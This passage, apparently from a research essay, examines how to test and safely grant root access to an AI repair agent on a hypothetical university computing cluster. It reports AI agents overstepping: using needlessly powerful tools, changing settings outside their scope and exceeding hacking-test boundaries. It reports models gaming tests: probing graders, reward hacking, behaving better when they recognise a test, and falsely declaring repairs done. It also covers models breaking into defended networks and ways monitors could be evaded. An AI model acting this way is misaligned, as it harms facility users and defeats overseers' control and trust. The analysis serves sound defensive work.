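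If the agent fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 actions, or 1,186 days. The run must be long enough that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of finishing it with at most one failure. If *m* is the expected number of failures in a run of that length, then e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 4.74 instead of 3. This applies only if staff leave the agent unchanged. If they repair it, they have a different agent and must start counting again.

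The test can also reject a good agent. An agent that does harm once in 300,000 actions on average has a third of the target failure rate, but only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 actions without a failure.

If an agent works at a steady pace, *T* years without a harmful action rule out a rate above 3/*T* harmful actions a year, however many actions the agent takes. Ruling out a rate above one a year therefore takes three years without a harmful action, and ruling out a rate above one a decade takes 30.

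### Why the real rate may be higher

The formula treats each action as an independent trial, like a coin toss, but a repair agent does much the same things every day. If 300,000 actions without a failure mostly dealt with the same 50 kinds of fault, they are strong evidence about those 50 but little evidence about any other kind. An agent that misreads the error codes of a new type of disk will probably misread them on every machine that has one.

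Emergencies are too rare for a trial of routine work to show how well an agent handles them. If shared systems on the invented cluster fail four times a year outside working hours, a 750-day trial would include about eight such failures. Even if the agent handled all eight correctly, the 95% upper bound on its rate of mishandling such failures would be 31%. The other 299,000 or so actions in the trial would add little evidence, because restarting an idle machine is a different job from rescuing a storage system.

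A low failure rate in ordinary work is almost no evidence that an agent resists prompt injection, because attackers choose what the agent reads. An agent might go wrong on only one log entry in a million, but an attacker who finds that entry can feed it to the agent every day.

The count also leaves out harm that nobody noticed, so it could miss a relaxed memory test for months. And a model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave better during the trial than afterwards.

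Finally, the earlier test record may no longer apply once the model or its tools change. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe the same difficulty with conventional software, where a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and only a long run without failures can show that it has not. Language models change too quickly for a 750-day trial. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in August, tested agents on administrators' work, and Claude Fable 5 had the best score. By October, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) was testing Fable 5.1 on faults in running applications.

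A vendor could quickly supply records of 300,000 actions from hundreds of other customers. Those records would help, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### Extreme reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than the invented cluster. The usual requirement for critical computers on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

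Testing cannot show that a system meets a requirement for extremely rare failures, because the tests would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

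Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a failure-free period *t*₀. The chance of surviving a further period *t* is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 750 days without a failure, there is only a 50% chance of another 750 failure-free days. Likewise, an observer can expect a billion failure-free hours with 50% probability only after already seeing a billion.

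Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

The invented cluster's target is still reachable. A rate of 1.5 harmful actions a year is about one every 6,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. But where a single mistake could release radioactive material, no trial of an agent could be long enough to justify relying on it alone.

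According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) warns against abandoning quantification altogether, because a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risks it could have measured.

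### Ways to need less testing

A developer's record or a sound design should count as some evidence that a new system is dependable. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating experts' confidence in dependability claims formally, since relying on their judgement is unavoidable. But prior evidence has to be very strong to replace testing. If a developer has met an extreme reliability target in all of *n* earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of meeting it again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of missing the target would still be one in twelve. Even this estimate assumes the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new language model.

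**Simulation.** Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their argument, for a system that makes decisions slowly but that engineers can test quickly. An agent that acts once every 3.6 minutes is such a system. A thousand simulated clusters, each with its own copy of the agent, would produce 400,000 actions in a day. Trials in *Incident-Arena* averaged 68 steps, and those with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 each, so model fees for 300,000 steps would be only about $15,000. Somebody would still have to build the simulator, make its faults as varied as real ones, and check whether each repair was right.

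**Deliberate fault injection.** Staff can create the emergencies that routine work lacks. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) breaks running cloud systems in 90 ways, including damaged disks and overloads that sustain themselves after the original cause has gone. If the university staged 300 varied storage failures and the agent handled them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such emergencies would fall from 31% to 1%. But staff can inject only the faults they think of.

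Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. This may be realistic for the small program that decides which of the agent's requests to carry out, but not for a language model's behaviour. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that no practical problem was yet simple enough for a proof to give nearly complete assurance. Researchers have since proved, with a computer checking every step, that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. Engineers could similarly prove that the repair program never reinstalls a machine on the protected list, but they would still need to check that the list is correct.

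If the storage system keeps deleted files for a month, staff can undo many wrong deletions in a few hours instead of losing a year's work. The director might then tolerate one mistake in 10,000 actions, which takes 75 days of error-free operation to establish instead of 750. A separate interlock also reduces the testing needed. After 3,000 actions by the agent and 3,000 trials of the interlock, all without failure, staff could support a claim that a mistake gets past the interlock roughly once in a million actions, but only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli caution that experiments cannot establish such independence at extreme levels of reliability.

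Of these options, reducing the damage each failure causes is the best use of effort for the hypothetical cluster, because it helps even if every estimate of the agent's failure rate is wrong.

### A test programme

A sensible test programme starts with tasks where mistakes do no harm and moves towards real work. Before it begins, staff should write down what counts as a harmful action and how long each stage will last. If they stop testing whenever the record happens to look good, they will overstate the agent's reliability.

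In a **replay of past incidents**, staff give the agent the logs and alarms from old failures and compare its answers with what turned out to be right. At 35 faults a day, a year of the invented cluster's records would supply nearly 12,800 cases. Replay is a good test of diagnosis on real faults, although a model's training data may have included published incidents. It can't test repairs properly, because a recording doesn't respond to commands. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which models proposed an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

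In a simulator or digital copy, the agent can act and staff can see what its actions do. The accelerator-commissioning agent that Hellert describes had to get a stable beam into a simulated storage ring. An attempt succeeded only if at least 80 of 100 simulated particles survived 500 turns, so the agent could not pass just by sounding plausible. Simulators are especially useful at shared facilities, where, as *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* notes, visiting scientists typically have only 48 to 96 hours of beam time.

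Testing in a simulator cannot show how the agent behaves in situations the simulator models incorrectly. Tests that present one fault at a time are also too easy, because an event such as a power cut at a computing centre would cause many faults at once. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the same agent fully resolved 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults and none in runs with about 60. The runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop.

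In **shadow operation**, the agent receives live data and proposes actions, while staff operate the system. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an early version on an experimental rig, where a language model read live measurements and advised the operators on starting it up. The researchers also fed the model impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, and it flagged them.

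Ninety days of shadow operation on the hypothetical cluster would produce 36,000 proposals. If none were harmful, the rate of harmful proposals would probably be below 1 in 12,000. Staff should decide what to do before they see each proposal, because people tend to go along with automated recommendations. Shadow operation tests the agent on the facility's real mix of faults, but once staff depart from the agent's proposal, nobody can learn where the rest of its plan would have led.

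Only live use tests the whole arrangement, including the approval process, the gateway and the users. It should begin with work that staff can easily undo. Staff should count the dangerous requests that the gateway refuses as well as the harm that gets through, because refusals will probably be more common and so reveal a problem sooner. The 300,000 clean actions in the basic calculation have to come from live use. Simulated actions may justify starting this stage, but staff cannot simply add them to the total.

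### Current scores on administrators' work

Published benchmarks mostly correspond to the simulator stage. The table gives the best automated result from five of them, including *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests database repairs. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so agents fail them much more often than they would fail routine restarts.

| Benchmark | Task | Best automated result |
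|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, May 2026 | 90 faults in running cloud systems | 78.5% repaired |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | 106 database faults | 17.9% repaired safely |
| Gao and colleagues, August 2026 | 12 infrastructure tasks, with root access | 77.8% of attempts perfect |
| Tian and colleagues, September 2026 | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 41.3 points out of 100 |
| Fu and colleagues, October 2026 | 20 tasks on running applications, with narrow permissions | 64.3% repaired safely |

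The scores cannot be compared with one another, and some are already dated. Only Fu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, while Tian and colleagues used cheaper models. *DiagDBench* (2026), a database benchmark from November with 454 expert-annotated test cases, still found persistent limitations.

The tasks in *InfraBench* are the closest to the invented agent's job. Its agents had root access and worked on storage clusters, a job scheduler and machines without power. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a system worked again and 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, such as through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, though all of those checks came from two tasks.

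An AI reviewer also examined the agents' 16,511 commands and flagged 27. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the grading system. The other five included deleting live database files and switching off a security system across seven machines. Those five amount to about one command in 3,300, a rate that would mean 44 such commands a year on the invented cluster. This is not a forecast, because Gao and colleagues warn that the counts are not a calibrated risk rate, and the tests included weak models. Claude Fable 5 had no flagged commands in 36 trials, but at the average of 32 commands a trial, that is only about 1,150 commands, too few to rule out a rate of one in 400.

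Fu and colleagues found that agents often failed even after making the right repair. The agent made every correct change in 1,638 of their 3,000 trials, but passed only 59% of those. Some agents declared success before the system had recovered, and others kept making changes until they undid their own repair. In 448 trials (about 15%), the agent failed after changing a setting outside the task's permitted scope. Letting the models reason for longer hardly helped. Among models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

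In *SRE-Marathon*, a set of fixed rules with no language model scored 33.5 points, more than all but one of the AI systems, and that system also relied on fixed rules to group alarms. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The test was harsh, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and about six were active at once, whereas the invented cluster has one new fault every 41 minutes on an ordinary day.

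### Control of physical equipment

Evidence on physical facilities is thinner. *OperAItor* (2026) had small language models make high-level decisions at a simulated chemical plant during 20 fault scenarios. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With software checking the agent's actions, three of the models each reduced this to between five and eight. Checking helped the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the most, reducing its stops from 13 to seven. But some results got worse when the checker was itself a language model. In four of the scenarios, no single action could have kept the plant running.

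Agents can be reliable at one step of operating an instrument and fail at another. In one set of tasks in *LabOSBench* (2026), all 12 agents selected the sample correctly every time, but none managed to tilt the stage by ten degrees. An average score would hide this, so a facility should check the results for each step, particularly the steps that could damage equipment.

### How often people fail

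To judge an agent's failure rate, a director needs to know how often the current staff fail. In a rare direct comparison by Chen and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of 106 scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The automated systems included two agents built on GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may be smaller now. Even the human experts failed in about seven scenarios.

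These figures describe difficult faults, so the university can't use them to estimate how often people make errors in 146,000 mostly routine actions a year. Its own incident records would be a better baseline because they cover the same machines and go back years. If its staff have caused about two serious losses a year, an agent that ran for 750 days without causing one would probably be no worse. If staff have caused only one in ten years, the university would need 30 years without a serious loss to show that the agent was as safe.

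## What is known about the models' own behaviour

A clean trial is reassuring only if the agent keeps behaving as it did during testing, which depends partly on the language model inside it. A director can ask how often the model misuses its access, how much harm it could do if it tried, and whether anyone would notice. A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, since one that almost never oversteps may also be the most able to defeat the facility's defences. Misuse here includes well-meant overreach, such as running a powerful command to finish a legitimate repair, and does not imply anything about what a model wants.

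### Using more access than a task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that 6 of 11 agents often chose needlessly powerful tools. Each of their 544 scenarios gave an agent a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with much wider powers. Any one of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools did this through the personnel system, with its checks and logs, while one of the powerful tools rewrote the database directly. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. The researchers counted a failure if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

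Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 failed in fewer than 10% of scenarios, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9%. Tool errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest failure rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, its worst result in any field. Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting makes powerful commands look like a legitimate response to failure. The repair agent only does troubleshooting, so every task it receives begins with a failure.

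Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce its use of excessive privilege. After such training, one small model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of excessive privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege use worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of excessive use to 27%.

In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. They also counted agents that turned to a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once, which the original measure had not counted even though a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked. With these cases included, Kimi K2.5's rate of over-privileged tool selection rose from 18.0% to 87.3%. They then labelled each tool with its level of privilege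 and instructed the agent to use the least privilege it could.

| Model | Used a powerful tool, no guidance | Used one, with labels and instruction | Finished without one, no guidance | Finished without one, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
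| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks the most restrained, but without guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means, so part of its apparent restraint came from giving up on tasks. Labels without the instruction mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to outside enforcement, not a replacement for it.

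None of this overreach required an attacker. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of ordinary use, found that when a request involved several targets, models repeatedly used a tool that reached everything, although they could have repeated a narrow action. Models also repeatedly switched to a more powerful tool when the one they had lacked an optional feature.

If 14 of the 140 daily procedures on the invented cluster returned a temporary error, and the agent responded as GPT-5.2 did without guidance, it would use a more powerful command than it needed about twice a day, or roughly 800 times a year. Most of those commands would probably do no harm, since the agent would still be trying to repair a machine, but each would expose more of the cluster to a mistake. The estimate is rough because the study used simulated tools, real faults do not always clear on a second attempt, and the strongest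 current models were not tested. Whatever the exact rate, the safest response is to withhold tools that are more powerful than the agent's task requires.

### Findings on newer models

Developers also build tests that tempt a model to misbehave. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in such tests. In rare cases during training, however, the model tried to game its grading, a form of reward hacking.

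When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and no cyber safeguards, the model went beyond its hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic attributes this and its earlier incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults in the models could affect an agent whose only instruction is to return machines to service.

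OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at "respecting task boundaries". Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests still found the model exceeded its scope.

### Ability to defeat network defences

Containment also depends on whether a model could get past its limits if it tried. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for models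 to find, but this one had none and followed many recommended defensive practices.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models improved very quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, which was small and weakly defended, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

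Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that three conditions made the new test easier than a real attack: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also consistent with a true success rate on that network as low as 78%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Real targets can also be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite, the top category.

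These conditions matter less for an administrator's agent than for an outside attacker. A facility deliberately gives its own agent a valid account inside the network, which is a head start like the one the models got from the setup error. Many university clusters have nobody watching at night, and a weekend is much longer than 15.4 hours. The most important difference is that a commercial model would normally have its safeguards switched on and would probably refuse to attack a network. But a facility might ask its vendor to loosen the safeguards if they kept blocking legitimate repairs, which can resemble attacks.

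Passwords, firewalls and up-to-date software are therefore no longer enough to contain the strongest models. This weakens some of the protections proposed for the invented cluster. Its gateway and log server would be on separate computers with different administrators, but a model that can break into a well-defended company network might reach both. The university could send its logs through a one-way link, hardware that carries data in only one direction, so that the agent had no route back to the log server. It could also keep backups disconnected and use equipment that accepts new safety settings only from someone on site. These measures remove a connection, so they don't depend on the defenders being more skilled than the agent.

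The university could also choose a less capable model, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the same network. But weaker models repair fewer faults, and the smallest models in the privilege study were among the most likely to use powerful tools unnecessarily. A less capable model with a few narrow tools may still be safer than a more capable one with many, if it can do the routine work.

### Whether anyone would notice

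Tests can miss bad behaviour if the model recognizes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misuses its access once in 1,000 real tasks but only once in 100,000 when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 90% of tests. The measured rate would be:

0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/9,200

The test would make the model look about nine times safer than it is. More testing of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

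Rates of evaluation awareness, or how often models recognize that they are being tested, are hard to measure and go out of date quickly. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent using tools. That year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the company's account of how it tested the model) that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The two rates measure different things, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Several generations of models have appeared since, so neither rate should be used as an estimate for current models.

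Models that recognize a test do not always behave better. OpenAI describes a model that could correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obeying even dangerous instructions. OpenAI also found some reasoning about tests and rewards so elaborate that the company struggled to tell whether the model believed it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

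A facility can make its tests harder for an agent to recognize by using its own logs, machine names and ordinary faults. Shadow operation, in which the agent proposes actions based on live data but nobody carries them out, is even harder to recognize. The agent may still detect it, for example by noticing that a machine it asked to restart never restarted.

**Reading the model's reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a monitor can search these for signs of trouble. Google's alignment researchers point out in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that models tend to reason in language people can understand because they learned from human text. When a task is too hard to do without written steps, the relevant information must appear in those steps. A reader may still not understand it, and an easy but harmful command may need no written steps.

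Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If a developer penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts, the model might learn to keep taking them without mentioning them. A monitor that read only the reasoning would then wrongly record an improvement. The university should therefore check what happened to the machines as well as what the agent wrote.

Rare misconduct is hard to find afterwards. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's review of about 141,000 test runs missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents as serious. Few facilities could search on that scale, though the invented cluster would have far fewer actions to check, at 146,000 a year.

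Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model rather than its output. They can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognize internal patterns that tend to accompany deception or awareness of a test. They can also alter those patterns and observe the effect. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognized the test, which ordinary testing would not have revealed.

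Nobody can yet use these methods to certify that a model has no hidden tendency to misuse access. A probe detects patterns like those in its training examples, and researchers have few confirmed examples of a model secretly planning harm in real work. The methods also require access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. An open model provides this access, but the university would need specialists to use the methods.

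Even a good probe would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the invented agent's actions is harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,460 false alarms a year, or four a day, and catch a harmful action about once every nine months. Staff could check four alarms a day, but they would probably become careless long before a real one. Such a probe might be more useful for deciding when to pause an irreversible action than for proving that the agent is safe.

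### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument behind the new rating.

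Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, not to the company's safeguards or successful alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

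The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of the conclusions. These constraints are a reason to want a deeper review, but they hardly undermine the criticisms, since a company has little motive to make a review of its own safety evidence more negative.

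The limits on capability that reassured METR in its review offer almost no protection against the worst loss on the invented cluster. A catastrophe on the scale that Anthropic assessed would probably require a model to carry out a long and difficult plan without anyone stopping it, but wiping a storage server takes one command, which any of these models can write. The limits may not protect against larger losses for long either. AISI tested OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's, but its results show how quickly a limit on hacking ability can disappear.

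### Teams of agents

An operations team might divide the repair work among several agents, with one diagnosing faults, another reinstalling machines and a third testing them. Each agent could then have narrower access. But *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team can make less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model.

In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but meeting both goals was impossible. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's.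 The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two other models.

Better models did not always make safer teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A facility therefore cannot use a test of one agent to predict how a team of copies will behave, or assume that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

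Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered this. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation for the news task.

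A group chat helped some models only a little, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating what the whole system must achieve to be safe, and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in most cases, though Opus 4.6 still fell eight points short on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the remedy may work less well for others.

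The result complicates the case for least privilege, because keeping each agent strictly to its own task limits the damage it can do but also encourages it to ignore problems outside that task. On the invented cluster, the agent that reinstalls machines might notice memory errors and leave them to the testing agent, which might have instructions to check only the disks. Giving a safety lead authority to change anything, as in the experiment, would bring back the all-powerful account. The university could instead let the lead read everything and pause any repair while a person decided what to change. That seems a sensible compromise, although the experiment did not test it.

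### Good averages and rare exceptions

Most of what these models do with their access appears to be harmless, and newer models behave better in some respects. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, the model that Los Alamos installed on Venado. Simple instructions made most agents in the privilege study more restrained. An operations team could reasonably argue that hypothetical scheming by models deserves less attention than the tired administrators and faulty scripts it already has.

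That argument works well for narrow access, where one bad action wastes an afternoon and average behaviour matters most, but not for an account that can erase every user's files, because a single exception could outweigh years of good work. GPT-5 behaved better than its predecessor, but it still did not obey reliably, and it sometimes used forbidden tools after explicitly promising not to.

A model's circumstances seem to matter more than any overall average in judging how often it will overstep. Anthropic found four serious incidents in a scan of 481 million transcripts, but in many of those transcripts the model had no way to reach a real system. When Mythos 5 had internet access, a hacking task and no cyber safeguards, it overstepped in 21% of AISI's runs. A repair agent with root access would have far more power than the models in most of Anthropic's transcripts, and a far milder assignment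 than Mythos 5 had. Its rate of overstepping could be anywhere between those two rates.

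## Making the decision, granting access in stages and withdrawing it

The director has to decide whether to grant access even though nobody can say how often the agent would overstep its authority. An assurance case, which most of the literature calls a safety case, helps by putting the reasons for granting access and the reasons for doubt in writing, so that someone else can challenge them.

### How to build an assurance case

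Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and railways, oil companies and armed forces later took them up. The method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) begins with a claim and a definition of every term in it. One example is the claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Whoever writes the case has to specify which pump, what counts as routine and what "adequately safe" means. For an AI agent, the claim should also name the task, the system and the version of the model.

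The author must then show how the design controls each of the pump's three hazards (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection) and what evidence supports this. Hawkins keeps the reasons for trusting the evidence in a separate part of the case, because a missing hazard can go unnoticed in a long argument that mixes everything together.

At every step, the author looks for challenges to the case. Some would show that a claim is false, such as a record of the agent wiping the wrong machine. Others would mean that the evidence does not support the claim, as when the team discovers that its trial used last year's model. The author keeps any unresolved doubts in the document, and an independent reviewer then tries to refute the whole case.

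A thorough review takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. A university could not do that for every request, but a claim about restarting computers is much narrower. A system administrator from another university might test it in a week or two, as long as the operations team does not choose or pay the reviewer.

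In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that companies and governments use safety cases for the most capable AI models. Another paper, *Safety Cases* (2024), sorts the arguments into four kinds: the AI is unable to do serious harm, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Only the argument from outside controls is convincing for the invented cluster, because any current model could wipe a storage server and the evidence that models behave well is too weak to rely on.

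Feakins and colleagues criticize much of this work for starting too late. Developers finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing serious. Aircraft makers test their engines too, but the main reason to trust an engine is that design decisions made failure unlikely. If the operations team starts its safety case before building the repair program, it can still change the design when it finds a weakness.

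Writing a case can also change the decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, role-played an invented robotics company whose chief executive wanted to use a Google model throughout the business. They could not make a convincing case for such wide use, so they limited the model to writing code for the product team and added controls. Even then, they narrowed the decision from approving deployment to approving further work on the controls and evidence.

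Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to list the parts of a case they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on each one. The director of the invented cluster does not need to understand how a language model works internally if the case relies on limits outside the model, but is not ready to approve the request without understanding how the repair program recognizes a storage server.

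### The charge of confirmation bias

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as Hawkins recounts.

Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different lessons from the crash. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites it as an example of a paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Hawkins cites the inquiry's conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

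Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for supporting evidence and overlooking the rest. A post on a safety engineers' mailing list, headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argues that reviewers suffer from the same bias and that fixed rules based on past experience work better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some objections to them but accept that confirmation bias is a credible one.

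Facilities can use fixed rules to decide a few questions about agents, such as whether an agent should be able to delete backups, but they do not yet have enough experience with agents to write rules for most of the others.

Ryan Greenblatt raises a similar objection about AI companies in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that a company would release its model even if it could not make a good safety case, so its researchers would be under pressure to produce a flattering one. He prefers a report that compiles the strongest evidence on both sides. He acknowledges that the main argument against his proposal is that, without a safety case, people may treat a lack of evidence of danger as permission to go ahead.

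Greenblatt's worry applies less to a university, which can refuse an agent and carry on as before. The director can therefore leave the burden of proof with the operations team and still reduce the bias by asking the reviewer to write the best case for refusal before reading the team's document. *Safety Cases* suggests a similar pairing of safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, but also note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas the director would use both.

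### Three requests on the invented cluster

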